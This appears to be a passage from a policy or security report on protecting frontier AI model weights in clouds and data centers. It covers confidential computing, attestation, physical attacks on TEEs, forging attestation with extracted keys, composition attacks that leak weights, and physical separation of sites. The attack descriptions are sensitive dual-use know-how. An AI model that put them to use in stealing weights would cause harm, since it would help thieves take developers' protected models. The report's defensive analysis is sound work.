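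Encryption in use is the best argument for shared clouds. If the hardware hides the weights from neighboring customers, the control plane and the provider's staff, sharing a cloud with them matters much less. Someone who escapes from a virtual machine, forges an administrator's token or bribes a support engineer would get only encrypted data. The developer can check the protection through a signed proof from the chip instead of relying on a contract. It could also use any region with available accelerators, without waiting for a shielded building.

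According to *AI Security Priorities*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each called for confidential computing to protect their most capable models. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for serving customers. The experts consulted for that agenda ranked it the fourth most important AI security priority. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, co-wrote both the agenda and the paper with Anthropic and sells security services to AI laboratories, so the two documents are not independent endorsements.

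### From an encrypted file to an answer

Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a secure enclave. (The SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves are whole subnetworks of machines, not TEEs.) The operating system and the hypervisor cannot read a TEE's memory, and the hardware disables debugging tools that could reveal what happens inside. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed message that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded.

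Combining the designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, serving a model from a TEE works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weight file, uploads it to ordinary cloud storage and keeps the key in a key service.
2. The provider's host starts a TEE that contains a small loading program. The developer has already inspected this program and recorded its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
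3. The hardware computes fingerprints of the startup software, the operating system and the loading program as they load.
4. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a message that contains the fingerprints and the public key. The accelerator produces its own attestation.
5. The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with the approved ones.
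6. If they match, the service encrypts the weight file's key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the TEE has the private key needed to read it.
7. The TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the trip to the accelerator, and the accelerator decrypts them in its own protected memory.
8. A customer's request arrives encrypted, and the model's answer leaves encrypted.

The rule in step 5 is:

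key released = genuine signature AND approved fingerprints AND fresh message

The last condition stops an attacker from recording a valid attestation and sending it again later.

Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar process for containers. Each group of containers runs in its own small virtual machine with encrypted memory, and a separate service releases the key after attestation. The design treats the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted, which is close to what a developer in a shared region needs.

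Step 8 mainly protects the customer's data. It can make stolen weights harder to spot, because a network monitor cannot distinguish an encrypted answer from an encrypted piece of the model. A cap on outbound traffic still works, since it only counts bytes.

The key service should be out of the provider's reach, for the reasons given in the control plane section. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 benchmarks as also requiring that the key originate inside the TEE and never leave it. This is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the developer may have to keep a TEE running at all times just to hold the key.

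### What the developer still has to trust

The check in step 5 shows that approved software is running on a genuine chip, but not that the software is safe. The loading program has to be able to decrypt the weights, so a bug in how it reads incoming data could let an attacker steal them. A bug in anything packaged with it, such as the Linux kernel or the PyTorch library that runs the model, could do the same.

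An attacker could also tamper with the computer where the developer builds the loading program. The developer would then record and approve the fingerprint of a malicious program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that two parties build the program separately and compare the results, which works if the build process always produces exactly the same file. The key service also has to stop accepting old versions of the program. Otherwise, an attacker can start one with a known flaw, and the service will send it the key.

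The developer must also trust the hardware maker. Intel and AMD are separate companies from the cloud provider, so a provider using their processors cannot simply issue a false proof. AWS's Nitro Enclaves, however, rely on AWS's own hardware and hypervisor. That may satisfy a developer worried about outsiders or junior staff, but the proof gives less assurance to one worried about AWS itself.

Researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs with software alone. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's TEE, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory. It also lists Google's 2025 discovery that AMD processors could accept malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. Vendors can fix many such flaws with updates, but a state that finds one first can use it until the vendor fixes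 it.

TEEs have so many parts that further flaws are likely. *AI Security Priorities* says that even the most advanced TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, and that an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. Customers also struggle with the technology. According to VentureBeat, 84% of respondents to a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC reported problems validating attestations.

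Confidential computing also protects only the copies of the weights inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers serving a model, and they warn that an insecure backup can defeat it. They mention training inside a TEE as a possibility but leave the design open. If a developer trains a model without this protection, readable copies of the weights exist before the first step on the list, and someone has to destroy or guard them.

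### Two weaknesses in Nvidia's Blackwell chips

In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues criticize Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators for relying on the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) to isolate the accelerator's memory and verify its code. If an attacker breaks the processor's TEE, the accelerator has no fully independent defense. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a similar design in the previous generation, Hopper, where the protected area depends on both the processor and the accelerator.

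The draft requires an accelerator that can block the host from its memory even when an attacker fully controls the host. The accelerator must have its own key store and an identity that the manufacturer built into the chip. Before decrypting anything, it must cut off the host's access to the memory involved, and may restore access only after encrypting the results.

The second criticism is that commercial threat models, the lists of attacks that products are supposed to withstand, exclude physical attacks. A vendor can therefore regard a product as working correctly even if a technician can extract its secrets. The draft calls for tamper protection for every part of the accelerator that holds readable data, including the circuits that do the computing. For example, the chip might erase its secrets when someone opens it.

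Unencrypted links between accelerators are another gap. The draft requires encryption on all such links, but Nvidia removed it from NVLink, its fast link between GPUs, to improve performance in one mode that protects several GPUs together. Someone able to tap NVLink in that mode could read whatever data the GPUs exchange over it.

Nvidia's newer Rubin generation closes much of this gap. Its NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. Nvidia calls it the first TEE to cover an entire rack. The platform is in production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the clouds adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

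Rubin probably doesn't meet the draft's first requirement. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an Nvidia representative credits the rack's protection to the confidential computing feature of Vera, the platform's processor, which suggests that the accelerators still depend on the processor. Nvidia now makes both, so the developer has one fewer chip maker to trust, but a flaw in Nvidia's design could affect the whole rack.

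Encrypted connections make wiretapping harder, but Intel and AMD encrypted memory, and researchers bypassed that encryption. A developer considering Rubin should ask Nvidia in writing whether its threat model includes physical attacks, and have an outside laboratory attempt some.

### Cheap attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, academic groups published three physical attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD servers. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard.

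| Attack | Equipment cost | Hardware affected | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Gained access to protected memory and defeated attestation |
| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Read protected data and defeated attestation |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

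Researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack, which KU Leuven says needs only limited physical access to a server's main board. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack. Keysight (2025) notes that neither attack relied on software bugs or exotic laboratory equipment.

TEE.fail is the most relevant of the three attacks because it works on recent servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, which is within the budget of the attackers RAND classes as amateurs. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. The attack takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

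The underlying problem is that these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way every time. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them, and can sometimes work out a key from the pattern. The makers chose this method so that they could protect much more memory than older designs could. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it cannot fix the weakness on existing processors with a microcode update.

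The vendors do not dispute that the attack works. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and says physical attacks of this kind remain outside the product's scope. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

Their position is reasonable for many customers, because data centers have guards and cameras, and a remote criminal cannot attach anything to a memory slot. But it leaves the provider responsible for physical security, and the people with physical access are the provider's own technicians. Chuang and colleagues say on their poster that users of TEEs have to make sure they trust their cloud. A developer that adopts confidential computing to avoid having to trust its cloud is protected from remote administrators but not from technicians.

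### Why a stolen attestation key defeats the remote check

A key service checks whether a genuine chip signed the message requesting a key, but it can't inspect the machine that sent the message. Someone who has extracted a genuine attestation key can therefore use an ordinary computer to write and sign a message that falsely claims to come from an approved program in a TEE and includes their own temporary public key. Because the signature is valid, the service encrypts the weight file's key with that public key and sends it to the attacker, who can decrypt it.

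Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU jobs without TEE protection, by presenting an attestation from a different computer's GPU as their own.

If a key service accepts any genuine Intel chip, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key in a private workshop and contact the service from there, without entering the data center that holds the weights. The cloud provider's guards and cameras would not detect the theft. The attacker would still need a way to reach the service and a copy of the encrypted weight file, but cloud storage is easier to break into than a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design assumes that attackers may control the storage.

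The remedy is a list of approved processors. The developer adds each one when the provider installs it, and the key service rejects all others. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are introducing such lists, along with checks that a machine is in a known cloud. The key service should also require proof that the processor and the accelerators belong to the same machine.

With such a list, the attacker has to reach one of the registered servers, so the provider's technicians become the main risk. Protecting the attestation key better would not be enough to stop them. In another test, Chuang and colleagues took a blockchain application's private key from a TEE's memory without using a stolen attestation key. A technician could presumably look for a weight file's key in the same way while the TEE is using it.

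None of these experiments took weights from an accelerator. An accelerator's fast memory is in the same package as the computing chip, so there is no slot for an interposer. But an attacker with the key and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights without touching the accelerator.

### Leaking weights through permitted operations

Even if the TEE is not breached and the accelerator runs only signed code, an attacker who controls the host may still be able to choose which signed operations run and in what order. In a composition attack, the attacker combines operations that are harmless on their own but together reveal secret data.

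A simple case shows why signatures are not enough. AI models mostly multiply large tables of weights, called matrices, by lists of numbers. Take a matrix with two rows and two columns:

W = [3 5; 2 7]

If the matrix W has columns (3, 2) and (5, 7), multiplying it by (1, 0) gives the first column and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives the second. Multiplying and returning a result are both permitted operations, so a host that can feed in any list and read the answer can copy the matrix one column at a time. A real model normally passes each result on to many further operations, so the danger arises when a host can stop the sequence early.

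Thiergart and colleagues say current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. They describe two promising approaches. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the host's processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence, which a host would violate by trying to stop after the first multiplication. Ascend-CC would also address the first criticism of Blackwell, but chip makers need years to add such features to a product.

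The other approach is to use fused kernels. A kernel here is a program that runs on an accelerator, not the kernel of an operating system. Engineers can merge many small operations into one large kernel that never sends intermediate results to the host, then verify that it does not leak weights, either alone or in combination with others. A developer can do this without the chip maker's help, but its software becomes harder to write and change.

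Fused kernels look best suited to serving a finished model, which runs the same calculation every time. The calculations used in training change more often. Research on a model's internals is harder still, because researchers want to see the intermediate results that fused kernels are supposed to hide. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either approach can work for all these uses.

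### Hardware built only for weights

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, proposes a more radical solution called the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Outside systems could send it requests and receive answers, but the hardware would have no instruction for reading the weights out.

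One area of the device's memory would hold the weights and accept them only once. Fixed circuits would prevent the weights from passing into a separate area for requests, intermediate values and answers. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations. Because the device would be much simpler than a general-purpose GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it keeps the weights inside.

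Banks and governments already use similar devices, called hardware security modules, to protect cryptographic keys. Those devices do relatively simple calculations, whereas a weight module would need the computing power of a full accelerator. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against states, and predicts that the complete module is several years from production.

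Even a perfect module would have to give answers, and an attacker can use many answers to train a similar model, a technique called distillation. The proposal treats this as an unsolved problem. The links between modules would also need equally strong protection.

If the module works, it would strengthen the case for shared clouds much more than today's TEEs do, because a technician could carry one out of the building and still not have the weights. However, the Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available by then. A developer that plans its site around the module would have no time left to build a separate site if the module arrived late.

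### A vendor's standard for releasing keys

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the key release in steps 4 to 6. A developer signs a list of conditions for decrypting its weights, and a key service releases the key only to hardware that proves it meets them. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. The standard could help a developer that places its model with several clouds or in customers' own data centers. *AI Security Priorities* had said that the field lacks common attestation standards.

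Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the public tests prove little, since all 91 checks use made-up certificates and none verifies a GPU's cryptographic proof. The public demonstration runs the key service and the protected job in a single ordinary program. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud, but that is the company's account of its own product.

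The standard also provides no way to check whether an attestation key is still in its chip or an attacker has obtained it, so it does not protect against the attack that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks.

### The cost in speed

Encryption slows a model down mainly when data moves between chips. Once the weights are inside the accelerator's memory, the calculations run at their usual speed. Nvidia's operations guide says that designs that pass data through a shared buffer benefit most from faster encryption software.

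An example with invented speeds shows why loading the model matters little. Suppose the path to the accelerators carries 50 gigabytes per second without encryption and 10 with it:

without encryption: 2,000 gigabytes / 50 = 40 seconds

with encryption: 2,000 gigabytes / 10 = 200 seconds

If the model then runs for a week, the extra 160 seconds add less than 0.03% to the running time. Requests and answers are tiny compared with the weights. The links between accelerators are a bigger concern because the chips exchange data throughout every calculation. Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted in one mode, which suggests that encrypting it caused a significant slowdown.

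The available measurements come largely from Nvidia. It tested Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell with varying numbers of simultaneous users and text lengths, and reported "minimal performance overheads". For Rubin, Nvidia's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "near-native performance". *AI Security Priorities* still lists rigorous benchmarks as future work, and sets a target of less than 10% overhead for its proposed weight module. On current hardware, a small performance loss when serving customers is plausible, but a developer should measure it with its own model and with encryption switched on for every link.

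A TEE also disables the tools engineers use to find faults and measure performance, and some features of Nvidia's programming software do not work in confidential mode. These restrictions are harder on researchers who change their code every day than on a team that serves one finished model.

### Which attackers it stops today

The table assumes a well-built system with current Intel or AMD processors and Nvidia accelerators, and a key service outside the provider's control.

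| Attacker | Does confidential computing stop the theft? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A neighboring customer who escapes from a virtual machine | Usually | Whether the attacker also has a software flaw in the TEE |
| An intruder with the provider's administrator credentials | Usually | The key service must ignore those credentials and rely on attestation |
| A remote administrator working alone | Usually | The administrator needs a software flaw or help inside the building |
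| Someone with their own server and a stolen encrypted file | Only with a list of approved chips | Otherwise a key from any genuine chip may be enough |
| A technician working with an administrator | No | Together they have the access that TEE.fail requires |
| Someone who can alter the loading program or the chips | No | Attestation would approve the altered version |

Encryption in use is a substantial improvement for a developer aiming at SL3, where the attackers are criminals and individual insiders. It keeps most of the people counted in the previous section's ordinary region from reaching the weights, including those with remote access, even on hosts where administrators can still log in. The technicians remain a threat, but each would need a partner or a way to take over the operating system.

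SL4 is more doubtful. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize it, RAND's benchmark for that level calls for a TEE with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the threats their TEEs are meant to stop, so their current servers appear to miss the benchmark. A provider could argue that a locked, constantly supervised hall makes up for this. Under RAND's definition, the provider would be right if the hall and the TEE together stopped a routine state operation.

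Confidential computing cannot replace separation at SL5, because a top-priority state operation can recruit both a technician and an administrator, or use a flaw in the trusted execution environment that it has kept secret.

An isolated site without TEEs would also have a serious gap, because its administrators could read the weights over the internal network. To steal them, though, they would still have to get terabytes past the cap on outbound data or carry disks past a guard. In a shared region without such a cap, an attacker who breaks the TEE could send out the whole model in an afternoon. A developer that could build only one of these protections for an SL5 site should therefore choose separation, and add TEEs as one of RAND's eight layers when it can.

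## Choosing a degree of physical separation

Physical separation from other customers can range from a locked cage to a site with no outside connection. Many companies don't even have a cage. They lease racks in a colocation building, on the same floor as other tenants, and share the landlord's power, cooling and network rooms.

In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) argue that shared data centers give China an easier route to American models than hacking. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department. They point out that American and Chinese companies rent space in the same buildings, and that Beijing's intelligence laws bind the Chinese tenants. Short-term contractors swap servers constantly, so a tenant or technician with regular access could get past the keycards and cameras, then hide a listening device near the racks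 or replace a part with one that sends data elsewhere. Shah and Feldman think this is easiest overseas, where space is so scarce that companies take whatever they can get.

### Checking the colocation argument

According to Shah and Feldman, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. Both figures are supported, but the first counts sites and the second measures capacity. The first matches a projection in ABI Research's *How Many Data Centers Are There and Where Are They Being Built?* (2024) that 5,544 of 6,111 public data centers (90.7%) would be colocation sites by the end of 2025. In that count, a small colocation building counts the same as a hyperscale campus. The second matches Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, which puts non-hyperscale colocation at 20% of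 capacity.

Neither number shows how much capacity hyperscalers themselves rent. Synergy says they have 48% of world capacity and own the buildings that house almost 60% of that. The rest, about 20% of world capacity, is in leased facilities. Rented buildings therefore hold around 40% of capacity in total. But hyperscalers may lease whole buildings, so the share in buildings with other tenants is probably well below that.

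There is little evidence that frontier developers share data center buildings with Chinese companies. Shah and Feldman identify no such building and no theft. Fortune (2025) lists Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle among the companies investing in Johor, Malaysia, along with the Chinese operator GDS. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* places ByteDance and Tencent in the same area as Microsoft and Oracle. Neither article shows that the American and Chinese companies share a data hall.

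Shah and Feldman also imagine an American company training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant. That seems unlikely because frontier clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and would fill whole buildings. A copy of a model that serves customers in Southeast Asia is a more plausible target, since it might need only a few racks.

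Colocation and a multi-tenant cloud expose weights to different people. A colocation landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers and software, so someone who steals the landlord's passwords cannot use them to open a tenant's files. The main risk is from people who can get physically close to the servers, including other tenants. In a multi-tenant cloud, the main risk is from remote attackers, because the provider's control plane manages every server and other customers normally have no reason to enter the building. A hyperscaler that leases part of a colocation building faces both risks.

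Tenants with their own servers do not share a hypervisor, although Shah and Feldman list flaws in virtualization software among the risks of colocation. These tenants may still share cooling and building management systems, which Shah and Feldman also mention, and an attacker could use those for sabotage.

A hidden device near the racks would probably have trouble copying a whole model. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which is about inspecting someone else's data center, calculates that extracting a model with 70 billion weights at five kilobits per second would take over three years. At that rate, the two-terabyte model from the first section would take about a century, but a key would take only a fraction of a second.

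Unlike a remote intruder, the neighbor has its own fast internet connection on site. If a spy ran a cable from the developer's equipment to the neighbor's rack, data could leave through that connection and bypass the developer's cap on outbound data. Inspectors therefore have to check the cable trays and the space under the floor as well as the doors.

At a minimum, Shah and Feldman advise companies with frontier systems to know who their neighbors are. A disclosure requirement is worth putting in the lease, since landlords rarely volunteer this information, but it will not stop a state that rents through a front company.

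### Four degrees of separation

A developer that wants more physical separation than a row of racks provides has four main choices. The table assumes that the locked area, the hall and the building all keep an ordinary connection to the provider's control plane. Its entries are inferences from how the attacks in earlier sections work.

| Choice | Attacks it removes | Attacks it leaves | Can an existing building be converted? |
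|---|---|---|---|
| Locked area in a shared hall | Other tenants and their contractors touching the servers | Eavesdropping from nearby, tampering in shared cable routes, every remote attack | Yes, quickly |
| Separate hall | The same, plus devices hidden within a few meters | Interference with shared power and cooling, the building's own staff, every remote attack | Yes, if it is empty; with great difficulty if it is running |
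| Separate building on a provider's campus | The same, plus neighbors anywhere in the building | The provider's staff, shared campus utilities, every remote attack | Sometimes, if the developer takes the whole building |
| Disconnected site | Direct remote attacks, including forged tokens and flaws in internet-facing devices | Recruited staff, tampered parts, infected disks, eavesdropping if the site lacks shielding | Only if the management systems can run on their own |

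The first three choices in the table determine how the hardware is physically enclosed, and the last determines how it is networked. A developer can combine them, and the combination matters more than a choice's position in the table. A locked cage with its own disconnected network might be safer from a foreign hacker than a whole building connected to the provider's control plane, though the building would be safer from a spy using an antenna to pick up the hardware's emissions.

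Most developers should remove network connections first. Remote attacks are easy to repeat, and the attacker stays out of reach of the police. Without a network connection, the attacker has to send or recruit someone, so physical barriers matter much more.

**The locked area** is usually a metal cage, which looks adequate for SL3. The mesh stops people from touching the hardware but does little to block radio signals, so a developer worried about emanations would need shielded racks inside the cage. The weight and airflow of those racks might not suit a hall designed for ordinary racks.

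**A separate hall** has solid walls and its own entrance, so the developer can record everyone who enters. It is the smallest space that could reasonably serve as one of the SL5 draft's Red Zones. The draft also adopts the US intelligence agencies' alarm rules, which give guards five minutes to respond where secret material is in the open and 15 minutes where it is locked in approved containers. The five-minute limit seems right because running servers hold readable weights at all times. Meeting it requires guards inside the building or just outside it.

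**A separate building** adds a loading dock and a perimeter that no other customer uses. This prevents a simple attack in which the attacker's delivery waits on the same dock as the developer's new servers. It also leaves room for several layers of guards and fences. But the building's power may still come from a substation that serves the whole campus, so it may protect less against sabotage than it appears to.

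**A disconnected site** can be a cage, a hall or a building, but a poor perimeter would waste the effort.

### Converting a building or starting from nothing

Like Thiergart and colleagues, IAPS favors building security in from the outset, which it finds simpler, cheaper and sometimes necessary.

Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* describes converting a prefabricated data center into a SCIF, a room that meets the US intelligence agencies' security rules. Builders often have to remove the wall systems entirely, and the site has to shut down while they work. It may be unclear who built the original walls or what went into them, so inspectors may have to search for listening devices. The finished room can still fail accreditation. Armag sells purpose-built units and so has an incentive to make conversion sound bad, but the obstacles it describes are believable, and some would be worse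 in a hall full of liquid-cooled servers.

Government projects also favor separate facilities. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Government Computing Facility* describes a new building for classified supercomputers, with two separate data halls and 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. The US Department of Energy's *CX-034617* (2025) proposes new standalone facilities for another classified data center project. The department's stated reason is that its existing data centers lack enough power, cooling and space, not that they are inadequately separated. An AI developer could also run short of these resources before physical separation became the problem.

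The Oak Ridge building also gives a sense of scale. If each accelerator needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 100 megawatts would run about 67,000 of them. That is plenty for serving a model to a limited group, but well short of the hundreds of thousands in a frontier cluster. A developer therefore could not assume that a classified facility of ordinary size would hold its training run.

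MIRI's paper gives a more hopeful assessment of existing buildings. It argues that if the owner tolerates a leak of a few kilobits per second, the defenses become far cheaper and much quicker to install. This standard protects terabytes of weights, but not keys or short research secrets. A developer could accept the cheaper standard for the halls where the weights run and spend the savings on a small, fully shielded room for the key servers.

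### RAND's purpose-built site

In August 2026, RAND proposed the secure inference data center, a site designed for SL5 from the start. The site would run finished models, which is called inference, but would not train them.

The slides in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) probably show the method behind the report. They date from March, before the report, and do not name it, but Comer works at RAND and the design choices in the two are very similar. Comer and Young used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a technique from safety engineering. In STPA, the analyst starts with the losses the owner cannot accept, such as theft of the weights, and then works out which actions by people or machines could cause them. A conventional security review instead starts with a list of threats and adds a control for each.

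They first wrote down the steps a data center has to perform and sketched a generic design, then cut every step and feature they could. They defined what each remaining part was allowed to do, and repeated the process as the design became more detailed. This led to five decisions. The last column of the table gives the likely security benefit, which is an inference.

| Topic | Decision | What it takes away from an attacker |
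|---|---|---|
| Availability | The site tolerates delays and runs intermittently | Rushed repairs and emergency connections |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Remote logins and the update channel |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Flaws in features nobody needs |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Most chances to deliver a tampered part |
| People | Minimal presence on site | Most of the people worth recruiting |

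Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, this counts against converting a cloud region, however many controls the provider adds. But they give little evidence in their slides beyond their own exercise, and they note that accurate results depended on having experts in each subject.

RAND's August design has three main technical parts. The first is strict **partitioning**. Engineers divide the site into sections that each do one job, so that a flaw in the section that reads incoming requests does not expose the weights.

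One-way links called **data diodes** connect the sections. A simple diode is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. No software can make the sensor transmit, so even an attacker who controls both computers cannot send data backward. The receiver also can't confirm that a message arrived, as normal internet protocols require, so the sender has to add spare data for error correction or send everything more than once.

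The third part is **formally verified protocols**. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property for every possible input, as AWS did for its Isolation Engine. For example, an engineer might prove that no message leaving the model's section is longer than a fixed limit. RAND uses formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance, and its "concept-to-circuit" approach carries the requirements from the site's purpose down to the electronics. A proof covers only the property somebody thought to state, and large commercial accelerators are too complex to prove correct as a whole today.

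A request could pass through such a site like this, although a real design would probably have more sections:

1. The request arrives in an intake section that has no access to the weights. A small program rejects anything with the wrong length or format.
2. A diode carries the request to the section with the model.
3. The model computes an answer, using software that nobody can change remotely.
4. A different diode carries the answer to an exit section, which checks its size and format and releases it.

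The diode in step 4 is a harder problem than the one in step 2 because a data center has to send its answers out, and an outward one-way link will carry stolen weights as readily as answers. Its security depends on limiting how much data it carries. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes a terminal that avoids the problem by running the model on the user's own device and only receiving data. Srinivasan and Vasu have applied for a patent on parts of the design.

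Suppose 1,000 government analysts each get 100 answers a day, and each answer takes four kilobytes, or roughly 700 words:

1,000 × 100 × 4 kilobytes = 0.4 gigabytes per day

2,000 gigabytes / 0.4 gigabytes per day = 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years

The thief would also have to send a piece of the model in place of every answer, which the analysts would notice on the first day. A public service that gives 100 million answers a day would need enough outbound bandwidth to send out the same model in five days.

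### Whether it can be built now

RAND says companies or governments can build these sites today with proven technologies. Two years earlier, it wrote that SL5 was not achievable. The two statements can be reconciled because the new design excludes most of what makes SL5 hard to achieve. Nobody trains models or changes the software at these sites, and few people enter them.

"Proven" also applies more to the parts than to the complete design. Diodes and formal proofs exist, but RAND recommends that interested organizations begin with detailed design and prototyping. Its claim is good evidence that the design requires no scientific breakthrough, but not that a finished site has withstood a serious attack. The design also needs accelerators, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that suitable ones will be ready in time. A weak accelerator is less dangerous behind diodes and locked doors than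 in a shared region, because the attacker has to reach it first.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is hard to reconcile with the March decision to tolerate delays and run intermittently. The design might work for planning an evacuation in advance, but a dispatcher could not wait for a site to come back online.

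### Isolation does not decide ownership

Who owns a data center doesn't determine how separate it is from other systems, although people often describe the choice as one between a hyperscaler's cloud and a developer's own data center. Even a developer that owns its building can run it through a provider's control plane. A hyperscaler can also cut off one of its buildings from every other system it operates and staff it for one customer.

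Cloud providers already run separate regions for government work, some cut off from the public internet. Under a 2024 deal, Amazon and the software company Palantir operated the secure platforms and cloud services that hosted AI models for the US military, according to Fortune (2026).

Isolating the site determines whether an attacker elsewhere in the cloud can reach the weights. Whoever owns the site still hires the technicians, chooses the spare parts and profits if security slips. A developer worried that a provider might copy its model, as in the dispute over Anthropic's promises, therefore has a reason to avoid that provider's building even if it is perfectly isolated, while a developer worried only about foreign states may prefer the provider's building.

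Hyperscalers lease about two-fifths of their capacity, so the provider named in the contract may itself be a tenant whose landlord holds keys to the power rooms. The developer should find out who can open each door, approve each software change and alter each outgoing connection. If any of them is a company the developer has never dealt with, the site's threat model leaves that company out.

### The argument from hyperscaler expertise

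A common objection to leaving the large clouds is that they have the best security teams. Bastille (2026), a security vendor, says hyperscalers have spent years defending data centers around the world against advanced threats, and that government sites could learn from them. A developer that moves its weights to a newer company or builds its own site loses that experience just as it becomes a more attractive target.

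There is evidence for this. Amazon had already removed customers' memory from its hypervisor before Hertogh and colleagues attacked the hypervisor, and few small companies could have designed the Nitro System. A new operator also has to hire guards, write procedures and find its own mistakes, probably in its first year or two, when its customer already relies on it.

The objection is weaker as a general rule, because size and age didn't guarantee good practice even among the three or four biggest companies. When Microsoft lost its signing key, it was a hyperscaler with a large security organization, yet it lacked controls its competitors already had.

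Newer operators are also starting to compete on security. In October 2026, CoreWeave announced controls, similar to those of the larger providers, that let customers keep their own encryption keys and approve each support session. The announcement is a press release, however, and some of it describes plans. For example, CoreWeave "intends" to extend Nvidia's confidential computing across processors, accelerators and the links between them, starting with selected servers. The security chief of Fluidstack, another newer company, contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests interest in high security but is little evidence that the company has achieved it.

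There don't seem to be any independent comparisons of hyperscalers and newer operators, so a developer has to compare the particular teams it is considering. It could ask each for the results of its last few external penetration tests, or hire the same testers to attack a small cluster at each.

The choice also depends on the security level. At SL3, the site is connected and complex, and staff must monitor it constantly for criminals, so the hyperscaler's experience is very useful. At SL5, Thiergart argues that developers must radically reduce the complexity of their systems, because each added part is another target for attackers. A site with fixed software and no remote logins needs fewer of the skills that hyperscalers have in abundance and more of those found in classified facilities.

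Most importantly, the objection is about who should run the site. A developer convinced by it can hire a hyperscaler to build an isolated cluster and keep much of the expertise, though the provider's central security team could no longer monitor the cluster live. A one-way link could send security logs to that team, but it would be another route for data to leave, so it would need its own low cap on how much data it could carry. The team would see what had happened only afterward, and could respond only by telephoning someone inside.

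### Whether any site can hold out

Some security practitioners think nobody can keep a file in daily use secure for several years against a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service. They argue that the chips have to decrypt the file, people have to maintain the chips, and the state can keep trying. Some of the experts interviewed for RAND's 2024 report shared this view.

A related worry is that even if strict isolation and supply chain control would work, a company's managers might reject them as too disruptive, install something weaker and call it equivalent. This is quite believable, because the SL5 draft allows a company's own security chief to certify its site, and pressure from a product team might lead the chief to accept weaker measures as equivalent.

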